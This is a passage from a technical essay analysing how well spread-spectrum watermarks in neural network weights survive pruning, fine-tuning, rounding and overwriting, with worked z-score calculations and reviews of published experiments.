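Suppose the owner gives each of 1,000 customers a separate code across the whole model and tests a suspect file for all of them. An innocent customer's code is independent of everything in that file, including the guilty customer's mark, so the lemma applies. With the threshold at a z-score of 6.5, the chance of a false match is less than one in a billion for each code, by Hoeffding's bound, and less than one in a million for all 1,000 codes together. The guilty customer's code has a z-score of 84 on an untouched copy, so the owner could set the threshold far higher.

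*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) gives the same kind of guarantee for an informed detector, that a freshly drawn key is very unlikely to match any given unmarked weights. The detector compares the correlator's raw output with a fixed threshold, so it must also check that the suspect weights are close to the marked ones. Otherwise, very different weights could pass the threshold only because the difference is large. A z-score avoids this problem by dividing by the length of the difference. Either way, the guarantee relies on a randomly drawn key and fails if the owner picks the key after looking at the suspect file.

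If each customer's mark is a 64-bit message instead, the decoder will extract some message from any file, marked or not. In an unmarked model, each bit is a coin flip, so the chance that all 64 match one of 1,000 registered messages is about one in 20 quadrillion. Pagnotta and colleagues accept a mark if at least 90% of its bits are right, which would allow six errors in 64 and raise the chance to about one in 200 million. They mention that a match above 58% can count as reasonable proof. That would be a poor standard for a 64-bit message. An unmarked model would meet it about one time in twelve for a given message, and would almost certainly meet it for at least one of 1,000.

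### What pruning should do

Random pruning fits the lemma exactly because the choice of weights doesn't depend on the code. If a share s of the weights survives, the mark's total falls from N·a to s·N·a, and the host's contribution falls from W√N to W√(sN). The blind z-score is the ratio of the two, so it is multiplied by √s. It keeps 71% of its value when half the weights are removed and 32% when 90% are removed.

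Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, so it leaves more of the host's interference in place. In a bell-curve distribution, the largest half of the weights by magnitude accounts for about 93% of the total squared weight. If we count only the surviving nudges, pruning the other half would halve the mark but hardly change the interference, and the z-score would drop to 52% of its original value.

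That estimate is too low because the nudges influence which weights survive. Suppose pruning removes every weight with magnitude below 0.0100, and a host weight of 0.0099 gets a nudge of 0.0002. A chip of +1 raises it to 0.0101, so it stays, but a chip of −1 lowers it to 0.0097, so the pruner sets it to zero. The positive weights that barely survive therefore tend to have chips of +1, and the negative ones chips of −1. Each contributes its whole value to the correlator, not just its nudge.

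To include this effect, let t be the pruning threshold and p(t) the height of the weights' distribution there. For a small nudge, the mark's contribution becomes

N·a·(s + 2t·p(t))

where s counts the surviving nudges and the second part comes from weights near the threshold, positive and negative. If q is the share of squared weight that survives, the interference is W√(qN). For a bell curve, s + 2t·p(t) happens to equal q. The z-score therefore shrinks by a factor of q/√q, which is √q.

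Tondi and colleagues found that a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve, described the weights in their networks well. The same method gives somewhat lower figures for this distribution.

| Weights removed | Random pruning | Magnitude pruning, bell curve | Magnitude pruning, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

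Pruning multiplies the blind z-score by these factors. In the 7-billion-weight example with 64 bits, removing 90% of the weights by magnitude would leave a z-score of about 6.9 per bit if the weights follow a bell curve. Random removal would leave 3.3, and all 64 bits would still be read correctly about 97% of the time. A thief who wants a working model would usually choose magnitude pruning, which also weakens the watermark less than random pruning for the same number of weights removed.

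When an informed owner subtracts the original from a weight that pruning has set to zero, the result is minus the original weight, which is a thousand times the size of the nudge in this example. At 90% random pruning, plain subtraction would give a z-score only about a tenth of that from blind detection on an untouched copy, which is worse than not using the original at all. The owner can avoid this by leaving the zeroed weights out of the sum.

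### Fine-tuning starts from the marked weights

In the pruning calculation, the thief's change depended on the code even though the thief knew nothing about it, and this helped the owner. The change from fine-tuning might also depend on the code, but in a way that hurts the owner. Training starts from the marked weights, so if the mark has made the model slightly worse, training may reverse the mark.

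A thief can recover very little of the mark from the weights alone if the weights look like independent draws from a bell curve. Under Su and Girod's formula for pictures, the best guess of the mark is each weight multiplied by a²/(W² + a²), which is about one millionth when a is a thousandth of W. Subtracting that guess would shrink the mark by about one part in a million. But weights with a regular structure could be more predictable. If the thief could predict each weight from the others to within a hundredth of W, the best guess would capture about 1% of the mark, and better predictions would capture more.

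Christ and colleagues base a theorem on this uncertainty. They draw each nudge from a bell curve of typical size ε and assume that a thief who has seen the marked numbers can place each original only within a bell curve of the same size around its marked value. The thief is then effectively changing the numbers without knowing which way each was nudged. Marking n numbers takes a change of length about ε√n, and they prove that removing the mark takes one of order εn/√(log n). They apply this to the biases in a language model's last layer, one for each token in its vocabulary. For 50,000 tokens, treating the second expression as exact gives a change 57 times as long as the mark. If the owner's threshold is half the expected reading, a random change of that length removes the mark about one time in 40.

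The theorem measures the altered model's quality by how far its weights are from the original weights. This suits random noise, but some rearrangements of a network change its weights greatly without changing what it computes. The theorem also doesn't account for training that moves the weights back toward their original values because those values work better.

A quadratic loss shows how that pull would work. Write w₀ for the full list of host weights and c for the code. Suppose the loss in fine-tuning is a bowl with its lowest point at w* and its curvature given by a matrix H. Each step of plain gradient descent at learning rate μ multiplies the distance from the lowest point by (I − μH). Starting from w₀ + a·c, the weights after k steps are

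w_k = [w* + (I − μH)ᵏ(w₀ − w*)] + a(I − μH)ᵏc

The part in square brackets is the weights the unmarked model would have reached with the same training. It doesn't depend on the code, so the lemma applies to it in full. Only the last term depends on the code, and it is the original mark after some shrinkage.

The amount of shrinkage differs by direction. Along a direction with curvature h, the mark shrinks by a factor of (1 − μh)ᵏ. A random code has the same average energy in every direction, so the share of the reading that survives is

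ρ = the average of (1 − μhⱼ)ᵏ over all N directions

and the informed z-score becomes ρ·√N·a/D, where D now refers to the changes that the unmarked model would have undergone. Suppose μh is 0.01 in half the directions and 0.0001 in the rest. After 100 steps, 37% of the mark survives in the steep half and 99% in the flat half, so ρ is 0.68. In perfectly flat directions, training leaves the mark alone, because the loss is the same with or without it. A direction that curves downward would make the mark grow.

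The steepness that drives this pull also makes the mark harmful. Averaged over codes, adding the mark raises the thief's loss by ΔL = ½a²·(h₁ + … + h_N). Provided the bowl has no downward directions and training is stable, it follows that

ρ ≥ 1 − 2μk·ΔL/(N·a²)

so plain gradient descent can only slowly undo a mark that does little harm. With 7 billion weights of RMS size 0.02, a nudge of a thousandth of that and a rise in loss of 0.001, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would cost the reading at most 0.007%. This uses the loss on the thief's data, which may be more sensitive to the mark than the owner's own tests.

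Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does little to help the thief. It shrinks the mark and the host by the same factor, so the blind z-score doesn't change. For an informed detector, subtracting the original no longer cancels the host completely. If the weights have shrunk by 1%, what remains of the host is ten times the size of the nudge in this example, but the owner can remove most of it by shrinking the stored original to match.

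### An optimiser that keeps only the direction

The bound above doesn't apply to Adam, a common optimiser for fine-tuning. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

*Adam and the Ants* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González, 2020) shows how the Adam optimizer can expose a watermark while the owner is embedding it. The experiment used the embedding method of Uchida and colleagues, which adds a term containing the code to the training loss, on an image-denoising network. With plain gradient descent, the distribution of the weights kept its shape. With Adam, it split into two spikes, one on each side of zero, because the weights had moved up or down by nearly equal amounts. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which left mainly the gradient's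 sign, and that sign depended on the code. An attacker could see the spikes without any key. The paper proposes applying a secret transformation to the weights, which restored the distribution's shape and also made the mark more robust to pruning.

The loss a thief trains on doesn't contain the code, but its gradient at the marked weights carries a slight trace of it. In the simplest case, the curvature acts on each weight separately, the unmarked model was already at the minimum, and the data adds no randomness. The gradient for weight i is then a·hᵢ·cᵢ, where a is the size of the nudge, hᵢ is the curvature, and cᵢ is the code's sign. Adam's first step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves the weight by −μ·cᵢ, against the mark, where μ is the learning rate. If the nudge is 0.00002 and the learning rate is 0.00001, two such steps would erase the mark completely, even if the thief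 didn't know it was there.

Most of a real gradient comes from the new task and the random choice of examples, and only a small part comes from the mark. Suppose the mark's part is a thousandth of the gradient's usual size. Each step then undoes about 0.05% of the remaining nudge on average, so about 61% of the mark would be left after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 10,000. If the ratio were one in a million, only about 0.5% of the mark would be lost after 10,000 steps. With Adam, then, how much of the mark survives depends almost entirely on this ratio, which theory doesn't provide.

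Brown and colleagues tried to protect their mark against fine-tuning by making it orthogonal to the gradient from one batch of text. A plain gradient step on the same batch, computed from the unmarked weights, then doesn't alter an informed reading. But a random code is already almost orthogonal to any gradient that doesn't depend on it. With a million weights, the typical overlap is about a thousandth of its maximum, so the adjustment changes little. It also doesn't address the pull described here, which arises because adding the mark changes the gradient.

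### What stays fixed as models grow

Larger models may be easier to mark, as the √N in the formulas suggests, but as with pictures, this depends on whether the limit is on each change or on the total. With model weights, the thief has a limit as well as the owner.

| | Thief's change per weight is fixed | Thief's total change is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's change per weight is fixed | z grows as √N | z grows as N |
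| Owner's total change is fixed | z stays the same | z grows as √N |

The table applies to informed detection when later changes are much larger than the nudge. For blind detection, the host weights take the place of the thief's changes in the calculation, so the left-hand column applies as long as W stays the same.

The two language-model schemes differ in whether the nudge shrinks as the number of weights grows. Brown and colleagues set it to 6σ/√R, where σ is the spread of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights they select. If each bit's code covers all R weights, the blind z-score is √R × 6/√R, or 6, for a layer of any size. Selecting more weights therefore makes the mark fainter but doesn't raise the score. Christ and colleagues keep the typical nudge fixed, so as the number of weights grows, the length of the change needed to remove the mark grows faster than the length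 of the mark itself.

The owner's real limit is damage to the model. In the quadratic calculation, the damage is half the total squared change multiplied by the average curvature. If the average curvature stays the same as models grow, a fixed amount of damage allows a fixed total squared change, and more weights bring no benefit. If the total curvature stays the same, the owner can keep the change per weight fixed and gain the full √N.

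A rough calculation for a single layer supports the second possibility. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. As the layer gets wider, the combined effect of random nudges grows as the square root of the number of inputs, and so does the output itself if the original weights also behave like random numbers. The relative error in the output therefore stays at about a/W. Across many layers, independent errors accumulate roughly as the square root of the depth, so a network of 100 layers with nudges a thousandth the size of the weights would have an error of about 1%. To keep that error constant, the owner must make the nudges smaller as the network gets deeper. On these assumptions, doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of weights and doubles the z-score, while doubling the number of layers leaves the z-score unchanged.

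## Measurements of how fine-tuning, pruning and rounding change weights

The informed z-score depends on how far later training moves the weights. Researchers can measure this on published models by subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it. The change ranges from well under a thousandth of the weights' size to more than their full size. The z-scores below are calculated from such measurements.

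### How far training moves the weights

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant in stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training rewards the good ones.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the change in weights between thirteen pairs of released models. The change is given as its length divided by the length of the original weights, which is D/W in the earlier formulas. This ratio ranged from 1.2% to 12.7% in seven pairs of base models and assistants. The developers of OLMo 2 published its weights after each training stage, and nearly all the change came from supervised fine-tuning. Three other models were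 trained further on code or mathematics for much longer, and their weights changed by 89% to 156%.

The table applies some of these figures to the earlier example of a 7-billion-weight model that carries a 64-bit message in nudges one-thousandth the size of the RMS weight. Blind detection in that example gives a z-score of about 10.5 per bit.

| Training after marking | Change relative to weights | Informed z-score per bit |
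|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 3,300 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4% | 2,500 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to assistant | 1.2% | 870 |
| Qwen3-8B, base to assistant | 8.4% | 120 |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 110 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to assistant | 12.7% | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, further training on code | 92% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, further training on mathematics | 156% | 7 |

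The last two rows are probably too favourable to the owner, because the formula assumes that training leaves the nudges in place. For the code and mathematics models, the cosine between old and new weights was 0.20 to 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If so little of the original weights is left, the nudges have probably weakened too.

A thief with one cheap graphics card would change the weights much less. Altaf fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 example answers in about three hours. The total change had a Euclidean length of 10.4 over about 358 million weights. That is a root-mean-square change of about 0.00055 per weight, compared with the 0.001 assumed in the earlier worked example.

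Other measurements of reinforcement learning also show small changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, reports a change of 0.1% in the main layers of a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of full training, and 0.015% for a 32-billion-parameter model after 100 steps of LoRA. The runs differed in model and length, so LoRA may not account for the whole difference. No weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix.

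The size of the weight change is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that raise the reward. The two reached similar accuracy on single tasks, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. A thief could therefore choose a method that interferes far more with the watermark while reaching similar accuracy.

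The owner must also subtract the right original. Altaf found that OLMo 2's supervised model had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, but 0.995 with a separately published checkpoint from the end of a training run, which was evidently the real parent. Subtracting the main release would have left the parent's weights in the interference and added a second set of host weights. An owner with good records should avoid this mistake, but an outside expert working from public files might not.

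### Which weights change

Reinforcement learning leaves many stored weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

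In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected to the fixed tolerance because the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers depends on their size. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training, and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

The two teams also explain the pattern differently. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is training on text that the model was already likely to write. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91% of its weights stayed the same, whereas DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Zhu and colleagues think that rounding hides many small changes, and when they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update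 Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) supports the rounding explanation. About 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored 16-bit values didn't change. At a typical learning rate, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction to reach the next stored value. Those steps add up only if the training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, as most does.

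Both explanations could be right, since familiar text may produce gradients that keep changing direction and never add up to a whole step. Either way, the result matters for the pull described earlier, by which training can undo a mark that slightly harms the model, because a weight whose stored value hasn't changed still has its whole nudge. If 70% of the weights are identical after reinforcement learning, roughly 70% of the mark must have survived, unless training reversed the nudges in the rest. Supervised fine-tuning usually gives no such guarantee, but in *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems changed only 15% to 31% of the weights in three models by more than a millionth.

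Reinforcement learning also tends to change the same weights across runs. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from one model but used different data and methods. In a middle layer, the weights changed in both of two runs made up about 58% of those changed in either, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The runs tended not to change "principal" weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the weight matrix, whereas supervised fine-tuning tends to change them. When Zhu and colleagues rearranged a layer without altering what it computed, the overlap in that layer fell to the level expected by chance.

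They use principal weights as a proxy for directions in which the loss curves steeply, because measuring curvature directly would take too much computation. If the proxy is good, reinforcement learning mostly moves weights in directions where the loss is fairly flat. That would be consistent with its small effect on the rest of the model, but it isn't a measure of how strongly training pushes the weights against a particular watermark.

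### A low-rank change is easy to subtract

The shape of a weight change matters when the owner has the original weights, because the owner can then detect the watermark better than a plain correlator does. The shape doesn't affect a plain correlator, by the lemma in the previous section.

Suppose a thief merges a LoRA update of rank 16 into a marked matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. When the owner subtracts the original unmarked matrix, the mark and the LoRA update remain. The update lies in only 16 directions, while the mark is spread almost evenly over all 4,096. If the update is much larger than the mark, the owner can find those 16 directions with a standard matrix decomposition and remove them, which eliminates nearly all the interference and less than 1% of the mark. Merging a LoRA update therefore does little to prevent informed detection, although rounding error would remain.

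The same method doesn't work on full fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning and preference training had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) reports nearly full rank for most of the matrices it examined in two instruction-tuned models.

Altaf points out that rank alone can make these updates look more like noise than they are. In the small Qwen model, the strongest direction of the fine-tuning update held 4.2% of the update's energy, against 0.6% for random noise, but many weak directions held most of the rest. Removing the strongest direction would raise the informed z-score by only about 2%. Removing hundreds of directions would also start to remove a substantial part of the mark.

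### How much damage a model can take

A watermark doesn't need to survive changes that ruin the model. Altaf added random noise to the weights of the base Qwen3-0.6B model, matching the size of the change made by its real assistant training, which was 12.7% of the size of the weights. The noise reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real training produced an assistant that scored 64.5%.

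Noise this strong would barely affect a blind reading, and in the 7-billion-weight example an informed reading would still have a z-score of about 82 per bit. A thief who tried to erase the mark by adding random noise would ruin the model long before erasing the mark. Fine-tuning can move the weights much further because it moves them in directions that keep the model working.

The same test gives a rough limit for crude pruning and rounding. Removing a random 1.6% of the weights changes them by 12.7% in total. If the weights follow a bell curve, removing the smallest 31% changes them by the same amount. Removing the smallest half changes them by 27%, and removing the smallest 90% by 75%. Rounding each weight to the nearest of 16 well-chosen, evenly spaced values changes them by about 11%, and using only eight values changes them by 19%.

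These figures are a guide to size, not measured breaking points. Pruning and rounding errors differ from random noise, a 0.6-billion-parameter model may be unusually fragile, and careful methods adjust the remaining weights to compensate. Four-bit storage can work, since the 32-billion-parameter run in *What Broke & Why* trained LoRA matrices on top of a model stored in four bits. Pruning 90% of a model is a less credible threat unless the thief also pays for a lot of retraining, so surviving it doesn't necessarily make a mark much more useful.

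Developers can compress the change from fine-tuning even more than the weights themselves. BitDelta stores only whether each weight went up or down, plus one step size for each matrix. In *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025), this reduced Qwen3-14B's average score on five benchmarks only from 71.3 to 71.1. If a mark is hidden in a much larger fine-tuning change whose values follow a bell curve, and the owner subtracts the public base model, this compression would lower the z-score by only about 20%. Radio receivers that keep only the sign of each sample have the same loss, about 2 dB.

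Altaf's noise test also allows a rough estimate of the loss's curvature. The noise raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.1 to 33.1, a rise in loss of 0.60. If the rise in loss grows with the square of the change in the weights, changes a thousandth the size of the weights would raise the loss by only about 0.00004.

This helps estimate the unknown in the earlier calculation for Adam, the ratio of the mark's part of the gradient to the gradient's usual size. Suppose the RMS weight is 0.02 and the gradient over about 440 million weights has a length of 1, the limit Altaf set in training other small models. The ratio is then about one in 6,000. At a learning rate of 0.00001, Adam would remove around 8% of the mark in 1,000 steps and 60% in 10,000. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since it relies on average curvature and a single small model. But it suggests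 that fine-tuning does little harm to the mark in a short job and may do significant harm in a long one.

### Rounding to 16 bits

Many language models are released in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. Between 1/64 and 1/32, for example, stored values are 0.000122 apart.

Suppose the RMS weight is 0.02 and the owner adds a nudge of 0.00002 to a weight already stored in this format. Saving the result rounds it to the nearest permitted value. For a weight near 0.02, half the gap between permitted values is 0.000061, which is more than the nudge, so rounding restores the old value. The gaps are narrow enough for the nudge to change the stored value only when the weight is smaller in magnitude than 1/128, about 0.0078. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 70% of them are too large for the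 nudge to change.

Some of the smaller weights jump a whole gap, so they move by more than the intended nudge. With these larger moves included, about 37% of the correlator's reading remains. In the 7-billion-weight example, the blind z-score would fall from 10.5 per bit to 3.9 before anyone attacked the model. If the nudge were ten times smaller, only 2% to 4% of the weights would change.

Altaf saw the same effect after shrinking a model's fine-tuning update very slightly and saving the result in bfloat16. The rounding error was 88% as large as the intended change.

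The result is quite different if the owner adds the mark to full-precision weights and rounds afterwards. These weights can lie anywhere between two permitted values. The nudge is about a sixth of the gap, so it carries roughly one weight in six past a midpoint, and rounding then moves that weight by a whole gap. The other five end up where they would have been without the mark. One full gap shared among six weights averages out to the original nudge:

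(0.00002 / 0.000122) × 0.000122 = 0.00002

The correlator adds up millions of weights, so only the average has to be right. Rounding also adds an error of about 0.15% of the RMS weight. This is slightly larger than the mark, but tiny compared with the host weights and much smaller than the change from typical supervised fine-tuning.

An owner who has only the bfloat16 file can imitate this by choosing about one in six of these weights at random and moving each by a whole gap in the direction of its chip. The probability has to vary with the gap, which is wider for larger weights. This method disturbs the network more than a small nudge to every weight would, but it preserves the average reading.

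The same reasoning applies when a thief rounds the weights to four bits. With 16 evenly spaced levels, the gap between levels is about a third of the RMS weight. A mark a thousandth the size of the RMS weight therefore changes the level of only about one weight in 335, but each of those weights moves by 335 times the size of the mark. If the weights vary smoothly across the levels, about 99% of the average reading survives, and the blind z-score hardly changes. The mark therefore survives much better when a thief rounds a marked model than when the owner adds the mark after rounding.

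### Hiding the mark where training can't reach

An owner can look for parts of a network that training doesn't alter, instead of spreading a mark at random and accepting some interference. Tang, Chen and colleagues prove in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning* (2025) that image networks can have such parts.

These networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Suppose a 3×3 filter is on a patch where every input value is 5. The output is 5 times the sum of the nine weights (plus a constant), so raising any one weight has the same effect as raising any other. Gradient descent then changes all nine by the same amount, so the differences between them stay fixed.

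Tang and colleagues express those differences as frequency components. Each component is a sum of the nine weights multiplied by fixed coefficients that add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every weight leaves the component unchanged. For a K×K filter and an input M values wide, these components are at horizontal frequencies M/K, 2M/K and so on up to (K − 1)M/K, and at the corresponding vertical frequencies. With a 3×3 filter and a 9×9 input, those are frequencies 3 and 6.

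The proof of exact invariance requires each input channel to be perfectly even. Real inputs aren't, so the designers add a side branch with a filter that lets through only slow variations, which keeps the components nearly constant. An earlier version, *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, calls the method a watermark, but "fingerprint" describes the test better because the owner compares components from the two networks rather than reading a message.

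Tang and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on one image dataset and fine-tuned them on two others. Every component they checked had a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with its original. Accuracy after fine-tuning was slightly higher than in networks without the branch.

The weakness is that a thief can alter these components directly. When Tang and colleagues overwrote them in a network with no special protection, its accuracy didn't change. They therefore trained the network to put pictures in a false extra category if someone disturbed the branch. Overwriting then cut AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures from 90% to 44%. Even without an attack, this protection lowered accuracy by up to about four percentage points compared with an ordinary network.

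The same problem occurs beyond image filters, in any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Plain gradient descent can't change the weights in a direction that none of the training inputs use. But that part of the matrix also has no effect on the output for those inputs, so a thief who finds it can replace it without changing those outputs. A random code puts only a small part of its energy in such directions. Fine-tuning can therefore change most of the mark, but a thief who doesn't know the code can't erase it by overwriting the unused part.

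One kind of training may also change the weights a lot in directions that another kind barely changes. An owner who expected reinforcement learning might put the mark in principal weights, since Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends not to update them. If a thief used supervised fine-tuning instead, it would change the weights that held the mark.

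## Experiments that embed a spread code in small networks

The calculations so far assume thousands or millions of weights per message bit, but the first experiment on a real network used about two. Later designs changed both the number of weights per bit and how the code was embedded, so the results test the √N rule over a wide range and also show that a mark can survive retraining for reasons that have little to do with processing gain.

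### Training the weights to fit the code

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, marked a network that sorts small colour pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They hid the message in one layer of 36,864 weights in 64 filters. Anyone can reorder the filters without changing the network's output if they rearrange the next layer to match. Uchida and colleagues therefore averaged the weights over the filters and used the 576 averages, which don't depend on the order.

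Each message bit has its own secret code of 576 numbers drawn from a bell curve. The detector is an ordinary blind correlator that outputs a 1 if the correlation is zero or more and a 0 if it is negative.

The embedding is less like radio. Instead of adding the codes to finished weights, Uchida and colleagues trained the network with an extra penalty. If a bit should be 1 and its correlator total is p, the penalty is

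log(1 + exp(−p))

This is large when p is negative and almost zero once p is well above zero. Training then adjusts the weights to classify the pictures well and give every total the right sign.

Uchida and colleagues spread each bit of a 256-bit message over all 576 averaged weights. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test pictures, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one, and the distribution of the layer's weights showed no visible distortion. Storing each bit in a single averaged weight, or in the difference between two, raised the error slightly, to 8.21% and 8.37% respectively, and visibly distorted the distribution.

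They then retrained the marked network on the same pictures without the penalty, and all 256 bits survived. The average penalty per bit rose from 0.000476 to 0.000866. Assuming the totals were all about equal, they fell from roughly 7.7 to 7.1. In a second test, they marked a network while training it on a different picture collection, Caltech-101, and then retrained it on CIFAR-10. There were again no errors, but the totals fell by about 19%, from 5.1 to 4.2, by the same estimate.

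Adding the message to an already trained network worked badly. Uchida and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the 576 averages that would give the totals the right signs. A change big enough to make all 256 bits readable raised the test error from 8.04% to 10.57%, while a smaller change left about a third of the bits wrong.

The likely reason, judging by their figures, is that the mark was roughly as large as its host. Before marking, the average penalty was 1.066, which is what random totals with a typical size of 2 would give, and which implies averaged weights of about 0.08. The change that made the message readable was also about 0.08 per averaged weight. This result comes from squeezing 256 bits into 576 numbers, so it gives little support to the view of Li and colleagues, in their 2021 survey, that owners have to embed a mark through training. Brown and colleagues could mark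 a language model directly because they had far more weights to work with.

After pruning the smallest 65% of the layer's weights, Uchida and colleagues could still read every bit of the message, and at 80% they misread two of the 256 bits. The penalty rose more slowly than when they removed weights at random, which agrees with the earlier calculation that magnitude pruning damages a mark less than random pruning does. However, they pruned only the marked layer and did not report classification accuracy for the pruned networks. For comparison, they cited compression work that had removed 42% to 78% of the weights in VGGNet's convolutional layers.

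A preliminary overwriting test gives a crude measure of how much extra weights protect a watermark. Uchida and colleagues embedded a second 256-bit message on top of the first. This corrupted 30.9% of the original bits in a layer with 576 averages, 8.6% in one with 1,152, and 0.4%, or one bit, in one with 2,304. If the errors follow a bell curve, these rates correspond to z-scores of about 0.5, 1.4 and 2.7. Under the √N rule, each doubling of the number of weights would raise the z-score by only 41%. The actual gains were larger, probably in part because the second message also required smaller changes in layers with more averages.

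### How many signs a layer can satisfy

Uchida and colleagues advised against embedding more bits than there are averaged weights, but Li and colleagues observe in their survey that the method can do so. Thomas Cover's 1965 work on pattern classification explains the limit on the number of bits. M adjustable numbers can usually give a list of random projections any required signs if the list is shorter than 2M, but usually cannot if it is longer.

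Later experiments fit that limit closely. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (Li, Tondi and Barni, 2020) repeated Uchida and colleagues' method with a steeper penalty, which worked better.

| Averaged weights | Cover's limit | Largest message read without error | Next size tried | Bits misread at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,152 | 1,024 bits | 1,200 bits | 15.7% |
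| 1,152 | 2,304 | 2,048 bits | 2,400 bits | 12.5% |
| 2,304 | 4,608 | 4,096 bits | 4,800 bits | 11.9% |

However, a message near the limit of 2M bits is of little use to an owner. The closer a message comes to that limit, the less room there is to push every total away from zero, and a tiny change to the weights can reverse the sign of a total that is close to zero.

Li, Tondi and Barni exceeded the limit by using the rounding method that Chen and Wornell had applied to images. They divided the possible totals into narrow bands that stand alternately for 1 and 0. Training only has to move each total to the nearest band for the intended bit, so the weights need less adjustment and the layer can hold more bits.

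The networks carried messages of 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 bits in the three layers without error. With all three layers marked at once, they carried 8,400 bits, also without error, whereas the older method misread 13% of the bits. The network's test error was 8.19%, against 8.73% for an unmarked network.

The bands come from a sine function that changes sign every π/10, or about 0.31, so a shift of 0.16 during retraining moves a total from the middle of its band into the wrong one. After a much larger shift, the decoded bit is no better than a random guess. Uchida and colleagues' totals were around 7 or 8 in the original experiment, so they would have to shift by about that much to change sign.

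This fragility didn't show in the mildest tests. The new message survived 20 and even 120 more rounds of training (epochs) on CIFAR-10 without errors. But when Li, Tondi and Barni retrained the network on traffic signs, 50.8% of the message's bits were wrong, compared with 41.8% for the older method. They took this to be a weakness that both methods share, but some of the older method's mark was probably still there, while there was no sign of the new one. An error rate of 41.8% means that about 149 of 256 bits were right, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, though that is too weak to accuse anyone of theft.

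When the marked layer was pruned at random, the two methods differed only after the networks were badly damaged. Both 256-bit messages were intact after 60% of the layer's weights were removed. At 70%, the rounded message had 6.6% errors and the older method's message still had none, but the networks misclassified 26% and 21% of pictures, respectively.

### Fixing the marked weights before training

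Tondi and colleagues reversed the usual order by using the frozen weights described earlier. Their experiments come closest to a dose-response test of spreading because they varied the number of weights per bit, S, from 1 to 40 and measured the errors after retraining.

The researchers used XceptionNet to tell real faces from generated ones, and DenseNet169 to classify either traffic signs or CIFAR-10 images. After training each network, they unfroze the marked weights and trained the whole network for ten more epochs. They fine-tuned some networks on 70% of their original data and others on a new task, such as telling cats from horses.

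The table gives some of the results. Each predicted error rate comes from converting the error rate for one weight per bit to a z-score, multiplying that by √S, and converting the result back to an error rate.

| Network and later training | Weights per bit | Bits misread | √S prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector, retrained on cats and horses, 256 bits | 1 | 16.8% | |
| | 3 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
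| | 12 | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| | 18 | 0.95% | 0.002% |
| Traffic-sign classifier, fine-tuned, 1,024 bits | 1 | 25.9% | |
| | 6 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| | 20 | 0.97% | 0.19% |
| | 25 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, retrained on traffic signs, 256 bits | 1 | 33.2% | |
| | 20 | 1.95% | 2.6% |
| | 40 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Spreading clearly works, and the rule is about right while errors are common. It is less reliable for predicting rare errors. In the face detector, the last few errors were much more persistent than the rule suggests, although 1.2% of 256 bits is only three bits. (The 0.01% in the last row is less than one bit, so it may be an average over several runs.)

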